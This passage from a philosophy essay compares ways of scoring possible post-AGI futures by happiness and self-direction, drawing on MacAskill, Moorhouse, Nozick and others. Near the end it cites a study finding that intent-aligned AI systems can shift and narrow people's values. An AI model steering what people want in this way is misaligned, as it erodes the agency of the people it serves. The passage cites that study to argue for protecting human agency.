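| Weighted sum | 0.9 − 0.7*w* | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3*w* |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Happiness, with a minimum level of self-direction | Ruled out | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Guided World ranks higher if only happiness counts. In the weighted sum, Self-run World ranks higher when *w* is more than 1/7, so a planner who gives happiness five times as much weight as self-direction would still choose it. If Self-run World's happiness falls to 0.5, *w* must be more than 0.4 for it to rank higher. A planner who multiplies the scores chooses Self-run World in both cases, and would switch to Guided World only if Self-run World's happiness fell below 0.225, a quarter of Guided World's.

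A weighted sum counts self-direction as part of what makes a life good. Multiplying self-direction by happiness makes it a condition for happiness to count, so Crisp's joyless novelist is no better off for running her own life. If a minimum level of self-direction is required, no amount of happiness can make up for falling below it.

The rules differ even more on MacAskill's blissful "happiness machines", which would get 1 for happiness and 0 for self-direction. A hedonist ranks their future first. Multiplying the two scores gives zero, which is close to how an objective list theorist would judge it. With a weighted sum in which *w* is 1/6, Self-run World scores 0.80, Guided World 0.78 and the happiness machines 0.83. A planner using this sum could therefore reject Guided World for having too little self-direction, yet choose the happiness machines, which have none.

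A minimum level avoids this. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) defends minimum levels for economies in which AI can do much of the valuable mental work. Ruan would let gains in one good make up for losses in another only above agreed minimums, including minimums for agency. More convenient entertainment, for example, shouldn't automatically offset the destruction of a community's health or autonomy. Ruan also thinks the separate scores should take priority over any single total, and that the people affected should help set the minimums.

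A tiny difference in self-direction can decide whether a world passes, so a blissful world with a self-direction of 0.49 fails while a miserable one with 0.50 passes. The planner could add a floor for happiness, but if it were 0.6, the less happy version of Self-run World would fail along with Guided World, leaving her nothing to choose. Every rule that counts self-direction is also open to the Pareto objection, unless self-direction is part of welfare.

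### Measuring a future's value with gambles

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares gambles to define what it means for one future to be, say, three times as good as another, which these scores alone don't do. Forethought, a research organisation, published the essay in MacAskill's Better Futures series.

They set the value of near-term extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible future" at 1. A best feasible future is what humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the ways the future might go. To value some other future *F*, we look for a probability *p* that makes these two prospects equally good:

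- *F* for certain
- a best feasible future with probability *p*, and extinction otherwise

The value of *F* is then *p*. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9.

This method requires a moral view that can consistently compare any two gambles, and the paper acknowledges that some reasonable views can't. It also distinguishes between thinking that a gamble is better and thinking that anyone should take it. Someone might hope for a gamble's outcome but believe it is wrong to risk other people's lives to get it.

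The main example in Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. The alternative is a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say their intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia. If that intuition is right, the utopia's value is more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

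We can also use their definition to test the two worlds' scores. If 0.18 and 0.64 are values in this sense, then getting Guided World for certain is only as good as a gamble with a 28% chance of Self-run World and a 72% chance of extinction. Many people who prefer Self-run World would still think Guided World much better than that gamble. A weighted sum with equal weights raises the 28% to 69%. So someone can accept the product rule's ranking of the two worlds but reject the size of the difference it implies.

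### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a common-sense utopia could lose most of its potential value through a single mistake. Its people might mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, or fill the world with nearly identical lives when diversity matters. They might also act on the wrong theory of welfare, as in the example of the happiness machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a world to a person whose life is going well in every way except that she has chronic pain. Her well-being may be closer to the average person's than to that of someone for whom everything is going well.

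One method multiplies a future's scores on several factors, so a very low score on any one of them makes the result low. For example, six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

In the essay's toy model, each of *N* factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but their expected product is (1/2)^*N*. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score less than 0.034, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible score, a mostly great future has to reach half of that, 0.24, and about 1.5% of futures do. At the 99.99th percentile, the one in the essay's formal definition, the best feasible score rises to about 0.64 and about 0.6% of futures reach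 half of it.

People may be content in a future that has fallen short. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with something mediocre. So the contentment of people in Guided World isn't evidence that their world is close to the best.

The essay's other main argument is about scale and doesn't rely on multiplying. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. There may instead be an upper limit to how much good humanity can do. Even then, if we count good and bad things separately and the common-sense utopia already gets halfway to the limit, using one part in 10²² of a vast civilisation's resources for bad ends may be enough to stop it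 from being mostly great. None of this helps us choose between Guided World and Self-run World, which have equal populations.

### Problems with multiplying

Multiplying makes sense only if a score of zero means that there is none of the thing in question. Suppose another researcher measures self-direction on a scale from 1 to 2. Guided World now gets 1.2 and Self-run World 1.8. If we use the less happy version of Self-run World, the products are

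0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 for Guided World and 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.90 for Self-run World.

Guided World now ranks first, although neither world has changed. A weighted sum would give the same ranking on both scales, because each world gains the same amount. But stretching the scale for one measure can change a weighted sum's ranking unless the weights change too, while a ranking by products stays the same.

It isn't obvious where to set the zero for self-direction, since even a person in Nozick's tank might choose among simulated options. Setting the zero for the value of a whole future raises a similar question. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that extinction could be violent or could follow a million pleasant years, and that these can't both be worth exactly zero. One of its authors agreed that the definition should at least have said "near-term extinction", and that only a very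 specific case would be worth exactly zero.

Some futures are also worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, objects that factors between 0 and 1 can't represent such futures, such as one where a civilisation spreads suffering wild animals across the universe. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely.

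Letting the factors go below zero wouldn't solve the problem. If happiness were −0.5 and self-direction were also −0.5, their product would be +0.25, so a future in which people were miserable and enslaved would count as good. If only happiness could be negative, more self-direction would lower a miserable world's score. With happiness at −0.5, a world with a self-direction of 0.8 would score −0.40, while one with 0.2 would score −0.10. The product rule is therefore best kept for futures that are good overall.

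The toy model also assumes that a society that does well on one factor is no more likely to do well on the others. But a thoughtful society might do well on most factors, and a foolish one badly on most. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the one at the 99.9th percentile, instead of 1.5%. Improving one factor can also worsen another, as in Guided World, where the advisers make people happier by taking decisions away from them.

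Double counting is another danger. A list theorist who scores welfare instead of happiness has already included self-direction. Suppose she averages happiness and self-direction, giving Guided World 0.55 and Self-run World 0.80. If she then multiplies by self-direction, the products are 0.11 and 0.64. Self-run World is now nearly six times as good as Guided World, instead of three and a half times, only because she has counted self-direction twice.

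The number of factors matters too. According to the critical blog post, if there are hundreds, the average future would have almost no value compared with a near-best one, so improving the future could be astronomically more important than preventing extinction. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If value is that fragile, the commenter argues, we will still get many factors wrong whatever we do, and might only raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. Protecting futures in which people are likely to get everything right anyway would then matter more.

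The reply is that this may hold for a hundred factors but not for five. People could also raise the only low factor, or improve all the factors together. With four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the product is 0.07, and raising the low one to 0.9 brings it to 0.59. Raising all five from 0.5 to 0.8 takes the product from 0.03 to 0.33. So the model can support very different priorities, depending on how many factors there are and which ones people can change.

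Moorhouse adds that a future with a tiny score could still be far better than the world today, because the scores compare each future with the best one. A common-sense utopia that achieved a hundred-thousandth of what was possible would still contain real joy, freedom and discovery.

### Ranking the way people choose

All these methods rank the lives people end up living. Suppose in one future a woman chooses to become a nurse after trying two other careers, and in another her advisers steer her straight into the same job. Someone might think the first future is better because of how she got there. MacAskill sets aside the question of whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process.

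Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. In the discussion thread, a reader, Rafael, suggests that society is more like a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and that people should improve the ship. He notes that, by the series' own estimate, society will probably miss the island. Moorhouse hopes that pursuing either aim would involve similar actions in practice, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. Rafael replies, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that the nearest improvement may lie in the opposite direction from the best society.

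Nozick proposes judging a society by how people come to live in it. The last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the experience machine, describes a "framework for utopia". He asks the reader to imagine that she can create any world she likes, but its inhabitants can leave and create their own. If she creates one where everybody serves her, they will leave. The only stable worlds are those that nobody wants to leave for another world that would last. In real life, the framework would be a society of many communities that people can join or leave, where no community can force its way of life on the others. Nozick doubts that one kind of life is best for everyone, or that anyone could design an ideal society in advance. He would let people try many kinds of community and abandon those that don't work.

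A community run like Guided World could exist within this framework if its members knew what the advisers did, agreed to it and could leave. The secret version couldn't, because people can't decide whether to leave an arrangement they don't know about. Children are a harder case because they don't choose where they grow up, and Nozick says someone must make sure they learn about the alternatives.

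*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such proposals "generator" visions because they specify how people should arrive at a future without saying what it will contain. A "destination" vision describes the end state. Rights to leave are part of a generator vision that the post calls liberal pluralism, and the post explains why they are hard to guarantee. Some authority has to stop powerful communities from trapping their members, and nobody can be free to leave that authority. Designers could also create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going, so having the same formal right as everyone else would not help them.

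In an earlier paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued that it isn't enough for AI systems to do what people intend, because a system can also change what they intend. Narrowing a person's wants may be the easiest way to satisfy them. In their simple simulations, an AI system could greatly change people's values even if its influence was only a tenth or a hundredth as strong as other influences. They therefore proposed making preserving human agency a separate goal, instead of assuming that it is part of what people ask for. But they also thought that AI systems would increasingly have to judge whether people were losing agency, which would leave an important decision to those systems.

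MacAskill sets out his own generator vision in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026). A viatopia is a society well placed to reach a near-best future, rather than an ideal one, even if nobody there knows yet what that future would be. It is an intermediate stage, like a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do. MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with aiming for a particular utopia, noting that past utopias often look terrible to later generations. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together.

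He describes what a viatopia needs by adapting John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are useful to people whatever else they want. A society benefits from wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever future it is aiming for. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win over time. Guided World could easily have wealth and peace, but if its advisers were wrong about what makes life good, its people would struggle to discover the mistake.

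### Value in itself or insurance against error

Viatopia protects people's choices because we might be wrong about what is good. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* contrasts this with liberal pluralism, which protects choice mainly because dominating people is wrong. The reasons overlap in practice. The post favours liberal pluralism, but mostly because nobody could check a claim to have found the correct values, and spreading the wrong ones might be irreversible. Nozick argues both that nobody can design the ideal society and that people have a right not to be forced into one.

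One way to tell whether someone values choice only as insurance against being wrong is to imagine that the uncertainty has gone. Suppose that after ten thousand years of debate everyone knows that an open version of Guided World would be the best place for them to live. Someone who valued choice only as insurance could then give it up, but Nozick would still let people leave. A reader of Forethought's newsletter wanted viatopia "all the way down", with society always open to improvement, mainly because people might wrongly believe they had found the answer. This reader still values openness mainly as insurance, but doubts that the uncertainty will ever go away.

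Other writers want people to keep making decisions for reasons besides guarding against moral error. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a vision in which AI tools strengthen human thinking but people still make the decisions. Its supporters hold that agency is part of human well-being and also helps people deal with moral uncertainty, so people would lose something by handing decisions to AI even if its advice were always right. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for treating all possible experiences as things that someone could score and add up. It argues that value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about. If so, no planner could assign the scores beforehand.

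A planner who isn't sure whether self-direction matters can still estimate how much it is worth protecting in case it does. Suppose she thinks either happiness is all that matters or the product rule is correct. Guided World is better by 0.10 on happiness alone, while Self-run World is better by 0.46 on the product rule. If she averages the scores, weighted by how likely she thinks each view is, she should choose Self-run World unless she is more than about 82% sure that only happiness matters. But this assumes that a difference of 0.10 on one view matters as much as a difference of 0.10 on the other. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one of the essay's authors warns against comparing moral views by giving each the same scale from 0 to 100%, because the scales match only in notation.
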